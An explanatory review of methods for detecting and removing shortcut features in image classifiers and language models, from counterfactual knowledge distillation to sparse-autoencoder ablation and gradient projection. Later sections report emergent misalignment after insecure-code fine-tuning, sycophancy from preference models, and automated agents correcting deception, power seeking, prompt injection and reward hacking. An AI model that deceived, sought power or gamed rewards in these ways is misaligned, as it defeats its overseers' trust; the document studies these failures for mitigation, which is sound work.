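A shortcut can be a property such as size rather than a distinct object. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a size shortcut found during work with the chemical company BASF on toxicity tests, which require counting follicles in rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has a single ring of granulosa cells, while a growing follicle has more. Attribution maps suggested that a trained detector wasn't counting cell layers, but they didn't show what it used instead. The generated counterfactuals turned primordial follicles into "growing" ones by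 making them bigger. Growing follicles usually are bigger, but size doesn't define the stage. The comparison between the two methods isn't exact, because the maps explained the original detector and the counterfactuals explained a second classifier trained on cropped images.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses such images to correct the model, which it calls the student:

1. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and alter it until the student predicts a different class.
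2. Show the original and the altered image $\tilde x$ to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, add $\tilde x$ to the training data with the original label $y$.
4. Retrain the student on the enlarged dataset and start again from step 1.

If the true class has changed, $\tilde x$ is a *true counterfactual*, and the student responded to a core feature. If only the student's prediction has changed, $\tilde x$ is a *false counterfactual* and exposes a shortcut. For example, an enlarged follicle that still has one ring of cells is a false counterfactual. The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals to the training data, with their new label, whereas Delzer and Bender discard them.

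The teacher can be an expert or, in experiments, an "oracle" network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The researchers use the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true to choose which round's model to keep.

Step 1 needs a generative model because adjusting the pixels directly to change the prediction usually produces an adversarial example, with a faint noise pattern that is meaningless to a person. The 2023 version searched among the images that a normalising flow, an invertible generator, can produce. Later versions use a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. Their search method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), sends the student's gradients through the diffusion model so that changes stay realistic. It first trains a copy of the student with smoother gradients, because the search could otherwise get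 stuck on tiny, meaningless changes. SCE is also designed to change only one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals for the same image, it blocks the changes it has already used so that later ones can reveal other shortcuts.

In the 2023 search, the researchers continued past the point where the prediction changed, until the student was 80% confident in the new class, because an image right on the student's decision boundary would hardly move that boundary in retraining.

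### Why false counterfactuals fill the minority groups

Let $c$ describe the mouth, from $-1$ for not smiling to $1$ for smiling, and let $s$ describe the watermark, from $-1$ for transparent to $1$ for bold. In the training data, smiling faces mostly have bold watermarks and the others mostly have transparent ones. Suppose the student has learned the score

$$f(c,s) = c + 3s$$

and predicts "smiling" when it is positive.

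A smiling face with a bold watermark, at $(1,1)$, scores 4. Changing only the mouth can lower the score only to 2, which doesn't change the prediction. Changing only the watermark does change it once $s$ falls below $-\tfrac13$. At $(1,-0.5)$, for example, the score is $-0.5$ and the student predicts "not smiling". But the face is still smiling, so this is a false counterfactual, and it belongs to the minority group of smiling faces with faint watermarks. Likewise, faces that aren't smiling get bold watermarks and fall into the other minority group.

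To produce a true counterfactual from $(1,1)$, the generator has to change the mouth and the watermark together. The result is near $(-1,-1)$, where the data already contains many examples. Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because adding them would increase the existing imbalance.

The method can also work when a minority group is empty. If every smiling face in the data has a bold watermark, a rule based on the mouth and one based on the watermark fit the data equally well. Reweighting can't help, because there are no smiling faces with faint watermarks to give more weight to. But the generator was trained on both smiling faces and faint watermarks, so it may be able to combine them. The teacher then labels the combination as smiling, which adds information missing from the data.

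### Five datasets with few counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested CFKD on five datasets:

- Square, artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the spurious feature.
- Smiling, faces from CelebA with a watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling.
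- Blond, also from CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17, microscope images in which a model has to recognise cancer and the hospital's staining is the spurious feature.
- Follicles, 1,507 images from the project with BASF, including 117 small growing follicles and 155 large primordial ones.

They used 1,000 images for each of the first four, and the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of those images. The table gives average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over the four groups. A model that uses only the spurious feature would score about 50%.

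| Dataset | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | Undirected generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 63.1% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 55.3% |
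| Follicles | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 65.9% |

CFKD scored highest on every dataset except Camelyon17, though on Blond it was only 1.6 points ahead of DFR. Undirected generation, which alters images with the same diffusion model but doesn't target the student's weaknesses, helped little or not at all, so producing more images isn't enough.

Bender and colleagues also replaced SCE with three other ways of generating counterfactuals. On Camelyon17, one left accuracy at 55.3% and the other two lowered it, to 50.8% and 48.4%. On Square, two of the three had no effect. The correction therefore depends heavily on which features the generator changes.

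They consider the comparison unfavourable to CFKD because the methods that need group labels received perfect labels. But CFKD also had privileged information, from an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. The 2023 paper calls the oracle unsuitable for practical use, since a developer with such data should train the model on it directly. The table therefore shows how well CFKD passes on a good teacher's knowledge, and a real expert might do worse. On Square with a weaker correlation, a human teacher improved the student, but less than the oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the student to chance performance.

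Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the chosen shortcut, since CFKD also raised accuracy when the correlation was zero. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher was correcting other, unknown shortcuts. The oracle may also have learned the task better from its additional data. CFKD remained effective on Square and Smiling when the correlation was perfect and the minority groups were empty. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests, but this is not independent confirmation because Bender helped develop the method.

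### When one class is rare

A model can also learn a shortcut because one class has very few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider $n$ positive examples, such as images of a rare disease, and a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class that is present in half of all cases. The probability that all $n$ positives have the same value of this feature is

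$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

For ten positives this is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about two would match across all ten positives by chance. More negative examples help because they show that the feature is just as common without the disease, but they don't help much with a feature that is rare among negatives, such as a copyright tag. Severe imbalance also makes training harder. In a test on Camelyon17 with 100 positives, average group accuracy rose as the researchers added negatives but fell at 30 negatives per positive.

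They then applied CFKD to three tasks: recognising smiles in CelebA, men in CelebA, and cancer in Camelyon17. This time they added both true and false counterfactuals. They compared CFKD with balanced batches, in which both classes appear equally often, and with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. The table gives F1 for 100 positives.

| Task | Negatives per positive | Balanced batches | Focal loss | CFKD |
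|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 10 | 77.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Smiling | 30 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Male | 10 | 80.1% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Male | 30 | 82.2% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 30 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 91.5% |

With 200 positives the advantage was smaller, and on Camelyon17 with 30 negatives per positive, CFKD and balanced batches both scored 91.5%. Hackstein and Bender attribute the gains to removing shortcuts. This can't be established from the F1 scores, because the datasets had no designated shortcut to measure. An oracle trained on better data also labeled 1,000 additional images for CFKD, and these labels could have helped even a model without shortcuts.

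### A generator that learns from the same data

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the diffusion model learned from the same biased images as the student. If nearly all blond people in those images are women, the generator may change hair and gender together. The teacher would then accept the result as a true counterfactual, although the student had responded to gender. The results with empty groups only partly address this problem, because the features involved, a watermark in a corner and a background behind a square, are easy to change separately. SCE's mechanism for changing one feature at a time works only for features in different parts of the image, but the colour cast in Camelyon17 covers the same pixels as the tissue. In one version of Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender found that CFKD didn't improve average group accuracy at all.

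A newer generator aims to separate overlapping features. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start from a large pretrained image model, which turns an image into a list of numbers $z$. Their method, DiDAE, shifts $z$ along a single direction $v_k$:

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k.$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image. The shift, of size $\delta_k$, moves the feature to its highest or lowest value in the validation data.

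The researchers report how much of the remaining error in average group accuracy each correction removes. On Blond, CFKD removed 35.5% with DiDAE and 23.4% with SCE. On a version of Camelyon17 with a perfect correlation, the figures were 35.0% and 22.2%, although DiDAE's results varied a lot between runs and SCE had only one run. On Square, CFKD removed more with SCE (90.6%) than with DiDAE (77.0%). The Camelyon17 result suggests that the method can also fill empty groups in real medical images, but DiDAE's components had already been trained on other pathology images.

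DiDAE still depends on the directions and the generator. In one test, a classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars partly by the rail tracks. Edits meant to change the tracks often rearranged the whole scene. Correcting this shortcut raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks, and classifying that image correctly would account for a gain of about this size.

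### What the teacher has to know

The teacher has to label the cases that are rare in the data correctly. An expert who has seen few small growing follicles may also judge the stage by size, and CFKD would then reinforce the shortcut. The 2023 paper argues that CFKD is in principle as robust to wrong labels as ordinary supervised training. This is only partly reassuring, because the teacher's mistakes would be concentrated in the minority groups, which have few correct examples to outweigh them.

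Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so a human teacher would have had to judge 4,000 pairs. With DiDAE, the teacher can instead make one decision per direction after looking at a collage of examples. On Square, this removed 80.1% of the error, compared with 79.2% when judging every image. On Blond, it removed only 20.9%, compared with 32.7%, because the directions did not separate the features as cleanly and one decision could wrongly admit or reject many images.

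### The cost of more classes

Each counterfactual changes an image from one class to one other class. With two classes, each image has one possible target class, but with ten it has nine, so the 4,000 counterfactuals would become 36,000. Delzer and Bender warn that this could quickly become infeasible. SCE produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on a high-end graphics processor, so even 4,000 would take more than two days.

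DiDAE needs no gradients and produces about 14 counterexamples per second on CelebA, which would reduce the time for 4,000 to under five minutes. On Camelyon17, it produces 0.35 per second, so 4,000 would take about three hours. These times don't include training the generator, which a developer may have to do when no pretrained one exists for the type of image.

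## Finding and removing unwanted features inside language models

DiDAE moves an image along a direction inside a network so that a person can judge the result. Language model researchers more often edit such directions in the model itself. They usually want to remove behaviours, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). An answer can be sycophantic in many ways and to any degree, so training data rarely comes divided into groups that a developer could rebalance, as images can be divided by whether the background is water or land.

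Some of these behaviours come from the training signal. Developers train language models partly with preference models, which score answers in place of human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favour answers that are long, heavily structured, full of jargon, vague or sycophantic, and that their scores often differ from people's preferences. A language model trained on these scores can learn to write such answers. Training the preference models on contrasting examples, a textual equivalent of generated counterexamples, reduced the mismatch with people's preferences.

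### A political slant from finance posts

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can change how it behaves on others. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,407 posts from Reddit finance forums, of which 2,385 leaned politically right and 1,022 were neutral. They fine-tuned a small language model on these posts, then tested it on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. Another language model scored each of 600 answers 0 if it leaned left, 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed, and 1 if it leaned right. The average score rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 afterwards.

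On this scale, the fine-tuned model was closer to the middle than the original model. The change is still a fault, because training on posts about personal finance should not alter what a model writes about immigration. The slant accompanied the financial advice only because of how the researchers selected the posts. A developer who had not thought of politics would have had no reason to label the posts by political slant.

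### Splitting activations into readable features

Like the channels of an image network, a single neuron (one number in a layer's activations) usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

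Here $x$ is the list of activations, $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not capture. Training the autoencoder minimises this error together with the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any one input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $x$.

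The image studies derived concept directions from images already labelled for a feature. A sparse autoencoder learns features without such labels, and people interpret them afterwards, mainly by reading the texts in which each feature activates most strongly.

### Switching off the features that a person rejects

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a text classifier built on a language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

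1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person examine each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the corrected classifier further on the same data.

Switching off every feature separately would take too many runs, so step 1 uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on an example and $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, setting that feature to zero changes the loss by about $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$. The researchers made this estimate more accurate by evaluating the gradient at ten points between zero and $f_i$.

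The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Step 1 produced 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language.

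The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
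| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing which features to remove by human judgement gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the same number with gender labels. Retraining on the same biased biographies improved the classifier further without bringing back its reliance on gender. Reweighting can't remove that reliance when the minority groups are empty. Here, the people judging the features supplied the missing information that being a woman does not make someone a nurse.

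Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance. This experiment only partly supports that claim, because they had selected the biographies to make gender a shortcut and so knew what kind of feature to expect.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a model from learning one. Like P-ClArC, it removes unwanted directions from the activations, but it does so while the model trains:

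$$a' = a - VV^{\top}a,$$

where the columns of $V$ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters*, the projection applies both when the model computes its output and when training computes the gradients. The later layers can't lower the loss by using the unwanted concept, and the earlier layers receive no signal to strengthen it.

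The directions come either from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Someone still has to identify which directions represent the unwanted concept.

CAFT's best-known test concerns *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or personal advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that 4.0% of answers were coherent and misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% after CAFT with principal components and 2.4% after CAFT with a sparse autoencoder. CAFT was meant to preserve the task of writing insecure code. The model did this in 93.9% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% after CAFT with principal components and 87.3% after CAFT with a sparse autoencoder.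 Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, note that Casademunt and colleagues also used CAFT against gender bias.

Blocking features during training can work when switching them off in a finished model does not. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examines a model that learned unwanted behaviour from training examples framed as warnings against it. Setting four features to zero while the model ran left the rate of the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning with those features at zero reduced it to 0%. According to the study, many features carry the behaviour, so the others compensate when a few are missing. SHIFT did correct a finished classifier, but it switched off 55 features.

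Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine set-ups. In each, the training data combined a trait to learn, such as answering in French, with one to avoid, such as sycophancy or hate speech. On average, other methods offered a better trade-off than CAFT between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The researchers' own method had the best results, although the uncertainty is too wide to tell how much better it is. They train a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. Because the add-on already supplies the trait, training pushes the model less towards learning it.

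*Preventative steering* does the same with a fixed direction, which developers add to the activations during fine-tuning and remove afterwards. A-ClArC likewise adds the unwanted feature during training so that the model learns to use other evidence. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that steering against sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) also changes which requests a model refuses, by an amount that depends on the trait. A developer who measured only sycophancy would miss this side effect.

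### Reading the spurious factor from the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the unwanted direction in the weights, so nobody has to name it first. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a change $\Delta W$ to add to it. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

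Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_k$, and writes to one direction in its output, $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the part's size, and the largest part comes first. The researchers argue that under certain conditions this part is the spurious factor.

Their argument treats $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients from $N$ training examples. The gradient from example $i$ has a spurious part $\alpha_i u_S v_S^{\top}$ and a task part with average $\mu$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

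- The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength $\alpha_i$ varies.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient $\mu$ spreads about evenly over $r$ directions. Financial advice, for example, covers mortgages, taxes and insurance.
- The link between the spurious factor and the task surprises the original model, so the average strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and the random variation between examples.

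The theorem then gives a lower bound on how well the first singular vectors match the spurious directions:

$$|u_1^{\top}u_S|\,|v_1^{\top}v_S| \;\ge\; 1-\frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right).$$

A perfect match gives 1. The number $\tau$ measures the variation between examples, and the term containing it shrinks as the dataset grows. With $\lVert\mu\rVert=2$, $r=16$ and a surprising factor of strength $\bar\alpha=10$, the bound is $1-4/40=0.9$ for a very large dataset.

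If the original model instead already associates the factor with the task, fine-tuning teaches it little about the connection, and $\bar\alpha$ might be only 1. The bound becomes $1-4/4=0$, which is uninformative because a product of absolute values is never negative. An experiment by Betley's group provides some support for this reasoning. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

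Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the empty bound as an advantage, because the method should not identify a natural correlation as spurious. But a natural correlation can also be a harmful shortcut. A language model has probably already learned that nurses are more often women, so this theorem may not cover the gender shortcut that SHIFT removed. The algorithm also still returns a result when the bound is empty, because every nonzero weight change has a largest part. When the assumptions fail, that part may belong to the task, so the researchers recommend inspecting it and checking for a clear gap between the first and second singular values.

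Their correction, GRASP, discards the first fine-tuned model but keeps $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix. It then fine-tunes the original model again and removes one component from every gradient $G$:

$$G' = G-(u_1^{\top}Gv_1)\,u_1v_1^{\top}.$$

This largely prevents fine-tuning from adding to the weights along $u_1v_1^{\top}$ but keeps the original model's component there. CAFT removes the whole direction from the activations, including information that the original model may use for valid purposes.

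The researchers tested GRASP on insecure code, subtly wrong medical advice and the finance posts. In each cell of the table, the first number measures the unwanted behaviour and the second measures performance on the task. For code and medicine, the unwanted behaviour is measured by the share of coherent but misaligned answers to general questions. The task scores are the share of insecure code, how closely the medical answers follow the training style (0 to 5), and the substance of the financial advice (0 to 5).

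| Training | Insecure code | Medical advice | Finance posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0%, 93.9% | 2.7%, 2.28 | 0.473, 0.77 |
| Directions removed from activations in training | 0.5%, 84.8% | 1.3%, 2.85 | 0.459, 0.87 |
| Directions removed from activations afterwards | not reported | 0.3%, 1.18 | 0.416, 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.0%, 92.3% | 0.5%, 2.28 | 0.397, 0.99 |

The second row shows CAFT with principal components for the code task and, for the other two tasks, a variant that uses directions from GRASP's search. The code result, with no misaligned answers in 800, is the strongest evidence for GRASP, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. This result also took three passes over the data. After two, GRASP's task score was 86.2%, slightly below the 87.3% for CAFT with a sparse autoencoder.

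On medical advice, GRASP suppressed more misalignment than the CAFT variant but preserved less of the training style. On the finance posts, it more than halved the political drift. The model gave better advice with GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned version gave worse advice than the original model, which scored 1.69.

In the medical and finance models, the first singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, so a single direction dominated. Unwanted behaviour fell when GRASP blocked that direction, which is better evidence than these ratios that the direction was the spurious one. The researchers had chosen tasks where they expected the assumptions to hold.

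### Mixed features, missing features and wrong labels

Removing a feature that has more than one meaning causes collateral damage. This is a serious problem for neurons. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them and gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons. Human raters found sparse-autoencoder features much easier to interpret, but these features may still have more than one meaning. Retraining can repair some of the damage, and GRASP avoids part of it by leaving existing features in place.

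The dictionary may also lack the feature that matters. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. SHIFT's search therefore treats the error as a separate component, which shows how much of a decision depends on something the dictionary can't explain, although a person still can't interpret that component.

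Mu and Chen had to deal with both problems in hospital notes. Their models predict whether a patient who has been in intensive care will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The models may rely on note templates or separator lines, which reflect how staff write instead of how ill the patient is. Mu and Chen's method, CAST, subtracts the features in a set $A$ of such artefacts while the model is fine-tuning:

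$$h' = h-\sum_{j\in A} z_j w_j,$$

where $h$ is the activations, $z_j$ the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ its direction. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in $h'$. This preserves medical information that the dictionary missed, but it equally preserves any shortcut that the dictionary missed.

People can also misjudge what a feature means, and reading thousands of features takes a long time. Mu and Chen instead used a language model to label each feature three times from the ten passages where it was strongest. CAST removes a feature only if the model labels it an artefact unrelated to mortality in all three runs. The runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88% to 93% of cases. The labels are therefore consistent, but the same model can repeat the same mistake, and Mu and Chen acknowledge that labels from clinicians would be a stronger test. They also warn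 that artefact features may carry valid clinical information, much as a pacemaker can.

One way to test the labels is to block the features and see how the predictions change. In one model, blocking features labelled as artefacts improved the predictions, while blocking the same number labelled as mortality-related made them worse. This supports the labels as a whole but doesn't show that each one is correct.

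CAST's overall benefit is less certain. In one configuration it raised AUC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the visible artefacts from the notes gave 0.855. In another, with a different language model, AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.852. All the notes came from one institution, so the test can't show whether CAST helps where staff write differently.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

A developer who can measure a behaviour may be able to correct it without finding the features that produce it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and other faults with little human help. In a larger, later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 developed and tested corrections themselves.

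They chose ten failures:

- agreeing with users' false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a proxy for the real goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They received a definition of the unwanted behaviour, the names of three to five benchmarks that measure it, the model's current scores and a hint on how to improve each one. They also had a survey of earlier methods, compiled by other agents, but did not see the test questions. An agent would propose a method, train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and submit it to a separate evaluator.

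The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new model had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}.$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1. The overall result was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator rejected models that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

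For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models changed by these methods did better than the original models on almost all the audits in which another AI system invented new situations and talked with the model. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

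Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The claim that general abilities survived also needs qualification, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

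Most of the corrections changed the training data or objective instead of editing internal features, although for jailbreaks the agents edited the direction associated with refusal. About three quarters of the methods trained the model on its own outputs. The deception model, for example, stated facts correctly but abandoned them under pressure, so the best method trained it to give its unpressured answer both with and without pressure. Training only on false statements could have taught it to contradict everything, so the agent paired true and false statements in identical wording. The model then had to use the truth of a statement to decide whether to agree. SPIRE balances its grey boxes for the same reason.

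Chen and colleagues also had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for this audit, so the score doesn't measure how well the correction would generalise.

The study automates the cycle of correcting a model and measuring it again, but people had already done most of the detection by defining the failures, checking the benchmarks by hand and selecting models that performed poorly on them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to test.

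## Whether a shortcut nobody suspects can be found

Researchers already knew about most of the shortcuts in the image studies and about the failures that Chen and colleagues' agents corrected. If detection works only for features that someone already suspects, combining it with mitigation will repair only faults that users already knew about.

### Models with planted faults

The best-known evidence for this pessimistic view comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They also trained faulty versions by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other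 classes moved more than 85% of them to the affected class, and as normal if none of the three signals moved more than 10%.

The researchers tested three types of explanation: attribution maps, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept direction the user supplies. Influence functions rank training examples by how much each affected the prediction for a given image.

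The researchers compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. An engineer who knows the spurious signal can examine images that contain it, and the faulty model's maps should then resemble a map that highlights only the signal. An engineer who doesn't know the signal may see only images without it, in which case she can notice a problem only if the faulty model's maps look different from a normal model's. The table gives both similarities for the hand X-rays. A good method would produce high similarity when the signal is known and low similarity when it is unknown.

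| Attribution method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Blur, known | Blur, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The maps showed a known tag fairly well but not a known blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown signal of any kind. For the tag, their own scale clearly supports this only for guided backpropagation. With the other three methods, the faulty model's maps were only weakly similar to a normal model's. But that difference isn't enough to identify a faulty model, because two normal models from separate training runs may also produce different maps, and the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with.

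The maps also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, the similarity between a normal model's maps and a map highlighting only the tag was 0.73 to 0.81, although the tag hardly affected that model's predictions.

The other two types of explanation worked only if the user already suspected the shortcut. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even then. When they supplied only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. With influence functions, the top-ranked training images for a faulty model contained the signal more often, but an engineer would notice this only after choosing a test image with the signal.

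Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Participants who received no warning about spurious signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each type of explanation. Those who received a warning gave it a median rating of 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other two types. The explanations therefore made people slightly more cautious, but without a warning they did not reject the model.

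### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the conclusion. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a map is informative.

Cardozo and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model it came from is faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. On one dataset, it was right for about 99% to 100% of the attribution maps. It did almost as well on maps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class, although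 they saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. On the other dataset, its accuracy was between 72% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Attribution maps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people don't see. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, so the experiment doesn't show that it would recognise a new signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also starts from a known feature. It plants a coloured patch in pictures of dogs, then checks whether its maps highlight the same patch in pictures of ships.

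### Common shortcuts and rare evidence

The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' scenario may never look at an image with the tag, but some training images must contain it, or the model could not have learned to use it. SpRAy, which clusters the attribution maps of a whole class, can find such images without anyone guessing what they contain. Lapuschkin's group found the padding around aeroplane pictures this way, after missing it when they inspected maps by hand. This is stronger evidence than finding a planted signal would be, because the researchers were not looking for the padding.

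Clustering works best when the model uses the shortcut for only some images of a class. Pahde and colleagues note that current methods look for unusual explanations or internal concepts, but a shortcut can be the model's usual strategy. Suppose a model recognises melanomas by a ruler whenever there is one, and the training set has 1,000 melanoma images. If 50 of them show a ruler, their maps form a small cluster that stands out. If 950 show a ruler, the small cluster consists of the 50 images without one, for which the model has to examine the lesion, so a reviewer who checks only that cluster will find sound reasoning. If all 1,000 show a ruler, there may be no second cluster at all. Adebayo and colleagues give an example of this last case, in which every X-ray from one age group has a tag.

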